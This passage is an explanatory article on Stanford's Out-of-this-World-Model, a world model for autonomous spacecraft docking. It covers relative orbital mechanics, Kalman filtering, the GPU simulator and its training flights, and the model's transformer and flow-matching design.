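# Stanford's world model for spacecraft docking (Out-of-this-World-Model)

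## Docking in orbit and what the Stanford paper proposes

Out-of-this-World-Model (OWM) is a neural network that predicts a spacecraft's camera images and motion-sensor readings after each firing of its thrusters. Duncan Eddy, Isaac Ward, Grace Ra Kim and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University built it to help a capsule dock with the International Space Station (ISS) without a pilot. A planning program uses the network to predict the results of many thrust sequences, scores those results and combines the sequences into one command, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. So far, the system has been tested only in a simulator.

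The four authors posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv at the start of September 2026. The *AMOS 2026 Program* (2026), for the AMOS Conference on space surveillance in Maui later that month, lists the work as a poster by Eddy titled *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*. It gives Kim's affiliation as the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which also hosts the simulator's code. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI supports Eddy. Kim holds fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and from a US defense program for graduate students, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work through an award that covers tuition and stipend.

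Press coverage began about three weeks after the paper appeared. Tomaswick (2026) described the system in *Stanford Engineers Teach Spacecraft to Dream Their Way to the Space Station*, published on Universe Today on 24 September. The Russian site iXBT published *28 000 км/ч и никакого пилота* (2026) ("28,000 km/h and no pilot") three days later, and the Polish site Chip.pl published a similar account. All three reports mention hundreds of thousands of simulated flights, but the training set holds about 500,000 simulator steps of a twentieth of a second each, or roughly seven hours of flying. The Russian and Polish reports also give a docking success rate of 53%, compared with 29% for a rival controller. "Docking" here means that the capsule came within 1 m of the port, without ever touching the station.

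Eddy and colleagues list three contributions. The first is an open-source simulator of the ISS and its surroundings that runs many flights in parallel on graphics processors. The second is the network itself, which takes in camera images and measurements of the capsule's motion and predicts a range of possible next observations. The third is applying both to docking, which they describe as the first use of a world model in space, along with a side experiment that uses the network's uncertainty to flag unexpected objects. The work is easy to confuse with another Stanford docking AI, the Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer. That earlier, separate project, introduced in Stanford University's *Designing spacecraft that operate like self-driving cars* (2024), speeds up trajectory planning.

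### Why aiming at the station misses

Both vehicles travel at about 28,000 km/h, but docking depends mainly on their speed relative to each other, which should be well under walking pace near the port. This relative speed does not behave in orbit as it would on a road or in a swimming pool.

NASA found this out in 1965, when James McDivitt tried to fly Gemini IV to the spent booster that had carried the capsule to orbit. According to Austin's *Meet me up in space!*, the booster was an estimated 120 m away when McDivitt spotted it. He pointed the capsule at it and fired the thrusters, but the booster seemed to sink and recede. Several more attempts went the same way, and a NASA engineer later admitted that the mission's planners had not worked out the orbital mechanics.

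The mechanics fit in three lines. George William Hill published the underlying equations in 1878, in a study of the Moon, and W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire adapted them to spacecraft in 1960. Call the approaching spacecraft the chaser. Put the origin at the station and let the axes turn with it as it circles the Earth, so that x points up, away from the Earth, y points forward along the orbit, and z points sideways out of the orbital plane. One prime marks a velocity and two primes an acceleration. Then

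x″ − 2n·y′ − 3n²·x = Fx / m

y″ + 2n·x′ = Fy / m

z″ + n²·z = Fz / m

where F is the thrust along each axis, m the chaser's mass and n the rate at which the station goes round the Earth, in radians per second. In the Stanford simulator the station orbits 6,795 km from the Earth's center, which gives n ≈ 0.00113 rad/s, or one lap in 93 minutes. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses the same rounded rate as its example of a low Earth orbit.

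The term 3n²·x is the tidal effect. A chaser above the station feels slightly weaker gravity than the station does, and if it keeps pace with the station, it moves in a wider circle at the same rate and so feels more centrifugal force. The weaker gravity accounts for 2n²·x and the wider circle for n²·x. The terms with 2n are the Coriolis effect, which deflects objects moving in a rotating frame at right angles to their motion. A chaser moving upward is deflected backward, and one moving forward is deflected upward. Sideways motion, along z, is independent of the other two directions and oscillates like a pendulum.

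Now take a chaser at rest 100 m directly above the station, with its engines off. With no thrust the equations have an exact solution:

x(t) = 100·(4 − 3·cos nt)

y(t) = 600·(sin nt − nt)

After 360 seconds, the longest time the Stanford simulator allows for one approach, nt is about 0.41. The chaser is then 124.4 m above the station and 6.6 m behind it, so it has drifted some 24 m further away without firing its thrusters. A rough check agrees. The tidal acceleration at 100 m is 3n² × 100, or about 0.0004 m/s², and half of that times 360 squared is just under 25 m. After a full orbit without thrust, the chaser would be back at 100 m above the station but 3.8 km behind it.

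Stopping the drift of the 12-tonne capsule in the Stanford simulator takes a push of between 4 and 5 newtons, about the weight of a pint of milk, while each of the capsule's thrusters delivers 400 newtons. The hard part is knowing which small push to give and when, and intuition is a poor guide. If a chaser repeats Gemini IV's mistake, starting behind its target on the same orbit and firing forward to gain 1 m/s, six minutes later it has moved about 320 m forward but also climbed 144 m. The higher orbit is slower, so after one full lap the chaser is nearly 17 km further behind than when it began.

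A chaser directly ahead of or behind the station, on the same orbit, can stay still without using fuel. Maier, Cunis and Nguyen (2026), in *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous*, work through a more useful case. If a chaser at height x above the target also moves backward at exactly 2n·x, where n is the target's orbital rate, the drift cancels and the chaser circles the target on a closed ellipse, twice as long as it is high, again without using fuel. At 100 m that speed is 23 cm/s. Otherwise, the chaser drifts away, and *Dual-Actuation Emulation of Scaled Relative Orbital Dynamics on a Free-Flyer* (2026) makes the same observation about any chaser that starts out higher or lower than its target and stops.

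Donald Mueller's 1962 report for the US Air Force, *Relative Motion in the Docking Phase of Orbital Rendezvous*, found that neither the Coriolis effect nor the tide could be neglected even at docking range. But Walter Schirra, who flew Gemini VI to within 130 feet of Gemini VII, thought the rest was fairly straightforward from there, and Austin cites later calculations that support him, showing that a pilot can fly by eye inside about 100 feet. Both views hold up. A chaser that covers the last 30 m at half a meter per second needs a minute, and in that minute the Coriolis effect alone carries it about 2 m off line, far more than a docking mechanism can tolerate. A pilot who watches the target and keeps correcting will hardly notice the drift. A machine has to watch and correct in the same way, so it needs some way to see the target.

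The equations treat the target's orbit as a perfect circle and the Earth as a perfect sphere, ignore air drag on both vehicles, and hold only while the distance between the vehicles is small compared with the size of the orbit. Maier and colleagues expect the error to be negligible for the approach they study. The equations also leave out rotation, but a docking capsule must arrive pointing the right way. Its thrusters are fixed to its body, so turning the capsule also changes the direction in which they push.

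The target can also make docking difficult. Goodman, in *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations of the Space Shuttle*, describes satellites that had no lights or radio beacon and were not designed for rendezvous. Exhaust from the Shuttle's braking jets could hit them, set them moving, strain their structure or dirty their surfaces. A space station is a more cooperative target, but it is crowded with modules, trusses and solar panels, and visiting ships are parked among its ports.

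### Guidance, navigation and control

Engineers split the flying into three jobs. Navigation works out where the chaser is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. Guidance picks the path from there to the port. Control turns the path into thruster firings and corrects any drift from it. The jobs overlap in practice, but dividing them lets different teams design and test each part.

A spacecraft navigates differently as it gets closer to its target. For example, ClearSpace-1, a European mission due for launch in 2028, is meant to capture PROBA-1, a 94 kg satellite from 2001. Under the plan Maier and colleagues describe, the spacecraft will navigate by its own absolute position until it is about 30 km behind the satellite. It will then measure PROBA-1's position relative to itself, at first with a camera that gives only direction, and later with a ranging device that adds distance.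 It will circle the satellite at 50 to 100 m to inspect it, then match its rotation and close four robotic arms around it.

PROBA-1 cannot help with any of this, so it is a non-cooperative target, and the chaser must rely on its own sensors. A cooperative target shares navigation data. For instance, two vehicles can exchange and compare their satellite-navigation signals to find their separation to within centimeters. Eddy and colleagues simulate both situations. Their cooperative setting gives position to within 5 cm and velocity to within 2 mm/s. In their non-cooperative setting, the position error is 1% of the distance, or 1 m at a range of 100 m, and the velocity error is 3 cm/s. The chaser measures direction and rotation equally well in both settings because it uses its own star tracker and gyroscopes.

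Sensor readings and forecasts of motion are both inexact. The standard way to combine them is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between predicting the state and correcting that prediction with sensor readings. It keeps a best estimate of the state and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

The drifting chaser can illustrate one cycle of the filter. Suppose the filter's estimate puts it 100 m above the station, give or take 1 m. For simplicity, suppose also that its velocity is known exactly.

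In the prediction step, the filter runs the equations of motion forward six minutes, and the estimate becomes 124.4 m. The same equations increase the uncertainty from 1 m to 1.24 m, because the tide separates paths that start at different points, just as it pulls the chaser from the station. A working filter would add a little more uncertainty for drag, imperfect thrusters and other effects the equations leave out.

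Then a measurement arrives. Say the non-cooperative sensor reads 126.4 m. Its error at that range is also about 1.24 m. The filter computes a weight, the Kalman gain,

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the square of the prediction's uncertainty and R the square of the sensor's. Here the two are equal, K is one half, and the filter moves its estimate half of the way from the prediction to the reading: 125.4 m. The new uncertainty is 0.88 m, smaller than that of either ingredient. Had the reading come from the cooperative sensor, with its error of 5 cm, K would have been 0.998 and the filter would have all but discarded its prediction. The corrected estimate then feeds the next cycle.

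Real filters do this for position, velocity and often attitude at once, using matrices instead of single numbers. They also repeat it far more often than every six minutes, because if the velocity were uncertain by 3 cm/s, as in the non-cooperative setting, the predicted position would be off by about 10 m after six minutes.

A Kalman filter uses two hand-written models. The motion model predicts the next state from the current one, and the measurement model predicts what each sensor should read in a given state. If both models are linear, meaning that their outputs scale and add in proportion to their inputs, and all errors follow bell curves of known width, no other estimator can achieve a smaller average squared error from the same data. Few spacecraft problems meet these conditions. The extended Kalman filter therefore replaces each curved relationship with its tangent at the current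 estimate, which works well in practice but is no longer guaranteed to give the smallest error.

### What a filter cannot do with a picture

Camera images are too complex for the measurement model. The simulated camera in the Stanford work produces color images of 512 by 512 pixels, or nearly 800,000 numbers each. Using them directly in a Kalman filter would require a formula for how each pixel's brightness depends on the capsule's position and attitude, which would have to account for the shape of the whole station, the gloss of its panels and the angle of the Sun. The tangent approximation also fails, because a pixel's brightness jumps from white to black when the edge of a solar panel crosses it, and the slope at one instant is almost useless for predicting the brightness at the next.

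So engineers first reduce the image to a few numbers. *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) presents a typical arrangement from the company Infinite Orbits. One stage of the software finds the target in the image, and the next locates known points on it, such as corners. The camera's position and attitude can then be calculated from where those points sit on the real object, because usually only one position and attitude would make them appear where they do in the image. Khan's slides pair this estimate with a conventional filter, which takes in the resulting numbers as it would readings from any other sensor and does not process the image itself.

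Those numbers are most accurate at close range. With the Stanford camera's field of view, two points 10 m apart on the station appear about 29 pixels apart from 100 m away. If the software misplaces one of them by a single pixel, the inferred distance is wrong by more than 3 m. From 20 m, the same mistake makes it wrong by 14 cm. Points further apart give a more accurate distance at any range, but this effect is why position errors in vision-based navigation grow with distance.

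Vision errors can be much worse than one pixel. Tomaswick says that sunlight glinting off a solar array, or a shadow suddenly covering part of the target, can completely disrupt the vision software. Such failures hurt a filter more than their frequency suggests, because the filter assumes errors of a known, steady size. If the vision system mistakes a reflection for a corner, its reading may be off by many meters, but the filter still weighs it as if it were accurate to one meter. Designers add tests to reject implausible readings, and Khan's software attaches a quality score to its output to help detect faults.

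Automated docking works despite this. Austin notes that SpaceX's software now docks capsules with the ISS without help from the astronauts aboard, whereas earlier visiting spacecraft flew alongside and waited for the station's robotic arm. SpaceX's Dragon does this with both crew and cargo. Russia's Progress freighters dock using a radar system called Kurs, and the station's crew can take over by remote control. In satellite servicing, Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles attached themselves to two working communications satellites, in 2020 and 2021, and took over their steering, though neither satellite had been built for docking.

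A learned system therefore has to do more than dock at a familiar port on a well-equipped station. The case for it depends on how well it handles targets that don't assist with docking, lighting that causes errors in hand-designed vision software, and conditions that change after engineers have finished designing it.

### Learning to act and learning to predict

Reinforcement learning is the older of the two approaches that the Stanford paper compares. A program called the agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a score called the reward. It earns points for getting closer to the port and a heavy penalty for hitting the station. An algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. After millions of steps, this produces a policy, a function that converts the current readings into a thrust. The competing controller in the Stanford trials was trained with proximal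 policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

A policy is quick to run, but in its plain form it contains no forecast to inspect, and what it has learned about reaching one port is mixed with everything else in its weights. It can sometimes reach a port it wasn't trained on. Eddy and colleagues gave their PPO policy the position of the commanded port as an input, and it reached one of the three ports left out of its training, the one whose approach resembled those it had trained on. Tomaswick's claim that such algorithms cannot handle a port that moves to another side of the station is therefore too strong as a general rule.

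A world model is a network that learns, from recorded experience, to predict what an agent will observe after a given action. The term is used loosely, and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds it applied to both driving simulators and neural weather forecasters. In OWM it has a narrower meaning. The network takes in a short history of images, motion readings and thrusts, compresses each moment into a numerical code called a latent state, and predicts how that code will change under the next thrust. It is trained only to predict what happens next, without any reward, so the recorded flights may include aimless drifting and crashes, which show how the capsule moves just as well as a clean approach does.

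The planner then chooses the thrusts by scoring predicted futures on how near they bring the capsule to the commanded port. To send the capsule to a different port, an operator changes the target in the score without changing the network. This is the main reason to expect a world model to cope better with a port it has never flown to. But the network must still predict correctly along the new approach, past parts of the station that it may have seen only from other angles.

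Eddy and colleagues compare the world model to the Kalman filter. Both take a state and an action and predict the next state, with a measure of uncertainty. The filter needs hand-written models of the motion and of each sensor, while OWM learns a single network that replaces these models. OWM doesn't require linear equations or normally distributed errors, and it can take a raw image as input because nobody has to write a formula linking position to pixels.

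An engineer can read a filter's equations, check the assumptions behind them and, where they hold, prove that no other estimator would do better. No such proof exists for a trained network like OWM. Its accuracy has to be tested, and good results on one set of flights are weak evidence about conditions absent from the training data. A filter also calculates its uncertainty from stated error sizes, so an engineer can trace a wrong figure to a wrong assumption. OWM's uncertainty is learned along with everything else, and it could be wrong in the unfamiliar scenes where a crew would most want to rely on it.

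The two could also work together. Along with the picture, OWM receives thirteen numbers at every step that give the capsule's position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate relative to the station, with simulated sensor error added. On a real spacecraft, another system would have to supply those numbers, and at close range the system estimating position and velocity would most likely contain a Kalman filter.

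## The simulated space station and the training flights

OWM was trained entirely on flights in a simulator that Eddy and colleagues built for the purpose. The simulator's physics comes from AstroJAX, the team's library of orbital mechanics code. They wrote it in JAX, a programming framework popular with AI researchers.

JAX mainly adds speed. It compiles a Python program into instructions for a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with thousands of small units that carry out the same calculation on different numbers at once. A single flight gains little from this because each step depends on the one before, but a GPU can simulate many flights at once. JAX can compile whole flights, including the sensors, collision checks and scoring, into one program. It can also calculate how a small change in any input, such as a thrust, would change the outcome. Eddy gives this ability as one of two reasons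 for building AstroJAX on JAX, although OWM and its planner do not use it.

On one Nvidia H100 GPU, the team took about six hours to simulate the 500,000 training steps and draw a camera image for each. That is about 23 steps a second, barely faster than real time. Drawing the images probably took most of those hours, because orbital physics takes little computation. Eddy and Kochenderfer (2026) report in *Brahe* that a laptop predicted the orbits of about 9,000 Starlink satellites over a full day in a minute and a half. That is 13 million positions if they used one-minute steps, as in their code example. Their formula was simpler than the docking simulator's, but even at a hundredth of that speed a laptop could compute 500,000 steps in about six minutes. Parallel simulation matters more for PPO, the rival controller, which trained on up to 25 million steps.

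### The forces and how the team checked them

AstroJAX includes many force models, including one for the gravity of irregularly shaped bodies such as asteroids. The docking simulator uses Earth's gravity, corrected for the planet's flattened shape, plus the pull of the Sun and Moon and the drag of the thin air at the station's altitude. It leaves out the pressure of sunlight, which AstroJAX can also model. The simulator computes separate orbits around the Earth for the station and the capsule and subtracts one position from the other, instead of solving the relative-motion equations.

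Eddy and colleagues chose this method because the simple equations omit forces that shape relative motion over longer periods. But their flights last at most six minutes, so the omitted forces have little time to act. Over six minutes, the Earth's flattening changes the path of a capsule drifting 100 m above the station by roughly 5 cm, compared with 24 m for the tide. The Sun and Moon pull almost equally on both vehicles. The simulator also has two simpler versions. One uses the relative-motion equations, and the other has no orbital mechanics, so the capsule moves as it would in empty space. The team used the most detailed version for all its results, but the relative-motion equations would probably have given very similar results over such short flights.

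To check AstroJAX, the team compared it with brahe, a separate library that Eddy and Kochenderfer wrote mostly in the programming language Rust. The two libraries' accelerations from gravity, sunlight and drag differ by one part in a billion to five parts in ten thousand. AstroJAX's coordinate conversions also matched reference values from the International Astronomical Union to about one part in a hundred million. This second check is more independent, because an author who misreads a formula can make the same mistake in two libraries. But companies such as Northwood Space and Kongsberg Satellite Services already plan missions with brahe, according to Eddy and Kochenderfer, so a large error in it would probably have been noticed.

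The two libraries agree much less closely on NRLMSISE-00, a model that estimates the density of the upper atmosphere from measurements of solar and magnetic activity. Their versions match only to within about 15%. This does not affect the docking results, because the docking simulator uses Harris-Priester, an older and simpler density model that needs no such measurements. According to AstroJAX's *Atmospheric Density and Drag*, Harris-Priester suits quick estimates and NRLMSISE-00 suits high-fidelity work. The choice hardly matters for a six-minute flight, since drag at the station's altitude shifts a capsule by a few centimeters at most.

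### Half a meter between neighboring numbers

A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits, while double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about sixteen. JAX uses single precision unless the programmer changes a setting. According to JAX's *Default dtypes and the X64 flag*, this is because AI researchers tend to value speed over accuracy, and double precision can slow their programs or fail to work on their hardware.

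Single-precision numbers hold about seven digits, which is plenty for a neural network but too few for the simulator, which measures the spacecraft's position from the center of the Earth. The station orbits at a radius of 6,795,000 m, and single-precision numbers of that size are half a meter apart. Docking in the simulator requires the capsule to come within 0.1 m of its target.

Rounding errors also build up over a flight. A capsule approaching the station at half a meter per second moves 2.5 cm closer in each step of a twentieth of a second, but rounding can shift a coordinate by as much as 25 cm in the same step. If those shifts are random, the 7,200 steps of a full flight would put the coordinate off by about 12 m. Eddy and colleagues therefore had good reason to run the simulator in double precision, where neighboring values for coordinates of this size are about a nanometer apart.

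Anyone who reuses the library has to make the same change, because AstroJAX defaults to single precision. Its *Configuration* describes that as suitable for most applications and recommends double precision for high-fidelity analysis and validation. Programmers must switch before JAX compiles their code, because a compiled function keeps the precision it started with. According to *Orbits*, single-precision velocities are accurate to about 0.1 m/s, a fifth of the highest speed at which the simulator accepts a docking. *Orbit Dynamics* gives an error of about one part in a million for accelerations and advises double precision for reference-quality comparisons. Eddy presents AstroJAX as a proof of concept and says it is "not intended to be a full-featured, high-accuracy astrodynamics library", at least for now.

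The simulator needs double precision when it measures positions from the center of the Earth. In the version that uses the relative-motion equations, positions are at most a few hundred meters, and single-precision values near 100 meters are less than a hundredth of a millimeter apart.

### The capsule and the station

The simulated capsule resembles SpaceX's Dragon and has a mass of 12,000 kg. Dragon has sixteen maneuvering thrusters of 400 newtons each. The team assumed that about four of them fire together in any one direction, which limits the force along each axis to 1,600 newtons. The limit on torque, or turning force, is 2,000 newton-meters, the amount two thrusters produce when they push in opposite directions, each 2.5 m from the center. A controller can command any force and torque within these limits, whereas real thrusters switch on and off in pulses.

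At each step, the simulator checks whether the capsule has docked. The capsule must be

- within 0.1 m of the target position at the port,
- moving at less than 0.5 m/s relative to the station,
- within 5° of the correct attitude, and
- turning at less than 0.5° per second.

From rest, the capsule reaches the speed limit after nearly four seconds of full thrust. It reaches the rotation limit after about a third of a second of full torque, or seven simulator steps. A controller that applies slightly too much thrust and torque will therefore break the rotation limit long before the speed limit. The flight ends as soon as the capsule meets all four conditions, so the simulator does not cover how the docking mechanisms then touch and latch.

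A flight also ends if the capsule hits the station, strays more than 750 m from it or runs out of time after 360 seconds. To detect collisions, the simulator divides the station into 313 boxes and treats the capsule as a 2.25 m sphere. It checks the sphere's whole path between one step and the next, because a fast capsule could otherwise pass through a thin solar panel undetected. All the boxes line up with the station's axes, so a box around a slanted part can take up more room than the part itself, and the simulator can record a hit where a real capsule would have passed. It can also miss a real collision, because a real Dragon with its trunk attached is about 8 m long and the sphere doesn't cover all of that length.

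The camera sits on the capsule's nose and points straight ahead, with a vertical field of view of 82°. Its images show the station against a textured Earth, the Moon and the stars, with light and shadow that follow the Sun's position. Each flight starts at a random moment in a seven-day window, so the lighting varies from flight to flight, but the flights don't cover the full range of lighting. The plane of the station's orbit turns by about 6° a day relative to the Sun, so a full turn takes about two months, and a week covers less than an eighth of it.

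### Eight ports, most of which a Dragon cannot use

The station model comes from NASA and shows the ISS as it was between February and May 2015. It includes Pirs, a module that Russia discarded in 2021 to make room for a larger one. The simulator offers eight ports on this station as targets. In the port names, "nadir" means facing the Earth and "zenith" means facing away from it.

| Port | Direction it faces | Mechanism | Role |
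|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony forward | Forward along the orbit | International docking standard | Training |
| Harmony nadir | Toward the Earth | Common Berthing Mechanism | Training |
| Zvezda aft | Backward along the orbit | Probe and drogue | Training |
| Pirs nadir | Toward the Earth | Probe and drogue | Training |
| Rassvet nadir | Toward the Earth | Probe and drogue | Training |
| Harmony zenith | Away from the Earth | Common Berthing Mechanism | Held out |
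| Poisk zenith | Away from the Earth | Probe and drogue | Held out |
| Unity nadir | Toward the Earth | Common Berthing Mechanism | Held out |

The mechanisms work differently. Under the international docking standard, which today's Dragons follow, the ship and the port carry matching rings that guide each other into line as they meet, and hooks then pull them tight. Russian ships use a probe and drogue. The ship pushes a rod into a cone on the station, and the cone guides the tip to its center, where a latch catches it. With the Common Berthing Mechanism, the ship stops about 10 m from the station, and an operator grabs it with the robotic arm, places it against the port and drives in a set of bolts.

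According to the mechanisms listed in the table, a Dragon could dock at only one of the eight ports, Harmony forward. It has no probe for the four Russian ports, and the other three are for ships that the robotic arm moves into place. NASA has since fitted Harmony zenith with a docking adapter, and Dragons now dock there too. The simulator ignores these differences and applies the same four conditions at every port. Its ports are best understood as abstract targets, each a position and a direction close to the station's structure. These targets are enough to test whether a controller can steer past obstacles and arrive pointing the right way.

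Three of the five training ports face the Earth, one faces forward and one faces backward. None faces away from the Earth, so the two zenith ports, which do, are the hardest test of whether a controller can handle a new approach. Unity nadir is an easier test because it faces the Earth, like three of the training ports.

No training flight headed for the held-out ports, so OWM had no close view of the modules around them. Some flights did circle the whole station from about 100 m away, and their cameras very likely recorded those modules at a distance. Eddy and colleagues write that OWM never saw the approaches to these ports or their surroundings, but for the surroundings this is probably true only of close views.

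### Sensor noise

The simulator adds random errors to the capsule's measured position and motion. The team defined three levels of noise.

| Setting | Position | Velocity | Attitude | Rotation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperative | 5 cm | 2 mm/s | 0.003° | 0.0006° per second |
| Non-cooperative | 1% of distance | 3 cm/s | 0.003° | 0.0006° per second |

Each figure gives the typical size of the error with all three axes combined. In the cooperative setting, the position error is half the 0.1 m that docking allows. In the non-cooperative setting, the error depends on where the simulator measures distance from. If it measures from the station's origin, as it does for position, a capsule at a port 20 m from the origin would still have an error of 20 cm, twice what docking allows.

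The errors follow a bell curve. If the simulator also draws each step's error independently, a controller can remove much of the noise by averaging. Averaging one second of readings, 20 in all, would reduce a 5 cm error to about 1 cm. Real navigation errors often persist for many seconds, and averaging does not remove those.

The non-cooperative setting is meant to imitate navigation by camera, but the simulated errors do not depend on the camera images. Glare and shadow do not make the position reading less accurate, and the images have no sensor noise in any setting. The setting therefore tests how well a controller handles less accurate measurements, but not how it handles the sudden failures that make navigating by camera difficult in orbit.

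### Three scripted pilots

The team wrote three simple programs, each with a different purpose, to fly the training flights without a human pilot. Every flight started between 100 and 225 m from the station's origin, with the capsule's nose pointing at the station.

The random pilot chooses forces and torques at random. If it makes a new choice at every step, most of the pushes cancel out, and after six minutes the capsule has typically gained only about 0.3 m/s along each axis. It would also be tumbling at several degrees per second, with its camera often pointing at the Earth or empty space. Such flights provide little information about the station, but they show how the capsule responds to a wide mix of commands.

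The orbit pilot circles the station at 80 to 130 m. Its flights provide long stretches of sideways motion and views of the station from all sides.

The dock pilot flies to one of the five training ports. Like the orbit pilot, it uses proportional-derivative control, a textbook method that behaves like a spring with a shock absorber. In one dimension the rule is

F = −k·e − c·v

where e is the capsule's distance from the target, v its velocity and k and c are fixed numbers. The first term pulls the capsule toward the target, more strongly the further away it is. The second slows it down. The dock pilot uses critical damping, which for a capsule of mass m means c = 2√(k·m). With a smaller c the capsule would overshoot the port and swing back, and with a larger one it would take longer to arrive.

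About half of the dock pilot's approaches met all four docking conditions, and the rest ended in collisions with the station. This kind of control steers more or less straight for its target, so many of the crashes probably came from flights that started on the far side of the station, which blocked their path. The team kept the crashes in the data so that OWM could learn what the moments before a collision look like.

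The dock pilot's success rate is also a useful baseline for the trained controllers. The pilot has no camera, does not learn, and receives the same noisy measurements as they do, but it still docks properly about half of the time.

All three pilots act on the noisy readings. Two capsules with the same reading may be in slightly different places, so the same command can lead to different results, and a network trained on these flights has to predict a range of outcomes. For every step, the dataset stores the true state, the noisy reading, the command, the reward and the camera image.

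### About a hundred flights

The 500,000 training steps amount to 6.9 hours of flying, enough for 69 flights of the full 360 seconds. The actual number of flights is higher because those that end in a docking or a crash are shorter.

The data company Claru's catalog entry for the non-cooperative version of the dataset, *owm-iss-numerical-v1-noncoop-goal-dt50ms-500k*, lists 121 flights and 7.73 hours, or about 556,000 steps. That is too many for the training set alone. The extra steps almost certainly belong to the validation set, about 50,000 steps that the team used to check the network during training. This is consistent with an earlier dataset with simpler physics, for which Claru's *owm-iss-noncoop-goal-dt50ms* lists 502,771 training steps and 52,373 validation steps. Together these make up the 7.71 hours listed for its 113 flights. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory shows the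 same total, 555,000 rows, on its page at the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

The 121 flights lasted 230 seconds on average. Without the validation flights, about 100 remain for training.

The press figure of hundreds of thousands of flights is therefore more than a thousand times too high. The mistake probably comes from the Stanford paper's remark that world models typically need hundreds of thousands to millions of transitions, or single recorded steps. A full-length flight contains 7,200 of them. Tomaswick and CHIP's *Sztuczna inteligencja „śni” o dokowaniu na orbicie* (2026) add that an ordinary processor would have needed weeks for the job. That may be true of rendering half a million realistic images, but a laptop could compute the physics of a hundred flights in minutes.

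The three held-out ports were kept out of OWM's training but not out of its validation flights. The dock pilot flew all the validation flights, which covered all eight ports. Eddy and colleagues measured the network's errors on these flights during training and kept the version with the lowest error, so flights to the held-out ports influenced which version the team tested. The advantage is probably small, since there were only about 16 versions to choose from, and the team also used validation flights to pick the version of its PPO controller. A stricter test would have kept the three ports out of the validation set as well.

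The training set contains few dockings. The team mixed the random, orbit and dock pilots in the ratio 0.30:0.35:0.35. The dock pilot flew about 35 of the 100 flights if the ratio refers to flights, but the number could be closer to 60 if it refers to steps, because docking flights tend to be shorter. Each training port therefore received roughly 7 to 12 approaches, and only about half of those ended in a docking.

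Half a million images also contain less variety than one might expect, because images taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A hundred flights are probably enough to learn how the capsule responds to its thrusters, since the same physics applies throughout every flight. They provide much less material for learning how the station looks up close, because a port may appear in only a handful of approaches, each under different light.

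## How the world model predicts the next moment

OWM takes in eight steps of camera images, motion readings and thrusts, covering 0.4 seconds of flight, and predicts the next step. It then adds that prediction to its history and predicts the step after. In training, it repeats this for 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds.

The network has about 6.4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes about 24 hours to train on a single H100 GPU. It is small for a world model that predicts images. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a 2-billion-parameter world model for the video game Minecraft.

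### Turning a moment into tokens

OWM is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Transformers work with tokens, which are equal-length lists of numbers. A token usually stands for a word or part of one in a language model, but in OWM it holds 128 numbers and stands for part of one moment of the flight.

Each kind of input has its own encoder. A small network called a multilayer perceptron converts the thirteen motion readings into tokens, and another converts the six force and torque commands into an action token. For camera images, a vision transformer cuts each frame into small square patches and makes a token from each patch. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, one frame would yield 1,024 tokens, too many to use in a long prediction. OWM therefore condenses the patches into a small, fixed number of image tokens, each a weighted mix of all the patches.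 Eight such tokens would hold 1,024 numbers in total, compared with nearly 800,000 in the original image.

The state and image tokens together make up the latent state, z. The action token accompanies them but is not part of z, because the network does not need to predict thrusts. The scripted pilots chose the thrusts in the training data, and the planner chooses them in flight.

### Attention within a moment and across time

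Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. From every token, the network computes three new lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j and converts the results into weights:

w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here q_i·k_j is the sum of the products of matching entries, and d is the length of the lists. The weights are positive and add up to one. The network averages the values with these weights and uses the result to update token i. Training shapes the queries and keys so that the most useful tokens receive the largest weights. OWM's main network has four blocks, each with eight attention heads that make these comparisons in parallel.

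Each block first applies attention among the tokens of a single moment. This lets the network combine the command with the capsule's attitude, which determines the direction of the push.

The block then applies attention across time. Each token draws on the most recent 32 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and never on later ones. This history lets the network average out some of the sensor noise.

Splitting attention into two stages saves a lot of computation. With ten tokens per moment and 32 moments, comparing tokens first within each moment and then across time takes 13,440 comparisons, instead of the 102,400 needed to compare every token with every other. Dreamer 4 makes the same split. OWM also stores the keys and values of past steps, so each new prediction requires calculations only for the newest step.

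### Turning noise into a prediction

A smaller network, the flow-matching head, takes the main network's output and predicts Δz, the change in the latent state from one step to the next. The model adds Δz to the current latent state to get the next one. Separate decoders can convert any latent state back into an image and motion readings, but the model does not need them to keep predicting.

The next readings are uncertain, mostly because of sensor noise. In the cooperative setting, noise alone makes two consecutive position readings differ by about 7 cm, while a capsule approaching at half a meter per second moves only 2.5 cm between them. A network that outputs a single best guess cannot represent the range of possible readings. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) describes how such predictors merge several possible futures into one blurry average.

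Flow matching trains a network to generate samples from a range of outcomes. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes it as a simple regression in which the network learns the velocities that carry random noise to realistic data. These velocities describe movement through the space of latent codes and are unrelated to the capsule's speed.

For each training example, the program draws a list of random numbers ε from a standard bell curve and picks a noise level τ, where 0 means no noise and 1 means pure noise. It then mixes the noise with the true change:

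x_τ = (1 − τ)·Δz + τ·ε

As τ rises from 0 to 1, x_τ moves in a straight line from the true change to the noise, at a constant velocity of ε − Δz. The head, f, receives the mixture, the noise level and the main network's summary of the history, h. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error of its predicted velocity:

L_flow = ‖f(x_τ, τ, h) − (ε − Δz)‖²
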